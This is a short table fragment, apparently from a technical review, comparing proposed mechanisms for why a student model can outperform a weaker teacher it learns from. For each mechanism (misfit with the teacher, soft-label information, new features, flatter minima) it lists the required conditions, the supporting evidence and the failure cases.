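| Misfit with the teacher | The student can represent the truth but not the teacher's mistakes | The theorem of Charikar and colleagues, and experiments on molecules | The student can reproduce the mistakes, or can't represent the truth |
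| Information in soft labels | The teacher's probabilities are informative and close to the true ones | No direct test with a weaker teacher's labels alone | Systematic errors in the probabilities don't average out |
| Learning new features | Hard features often occur next to easy ones the teacher can use, or pretraining has nearly found them | Proofs by Oh and colleagues and Awano and Suzuki, and small gains on altered digits | Hard features rarely occur with easy ones, or long training on wrong labels undoes the gain |
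| Flatter minima | Unknown | None on teacher size | With fixed features and squared error, flatness doesn't depend on the teacher |
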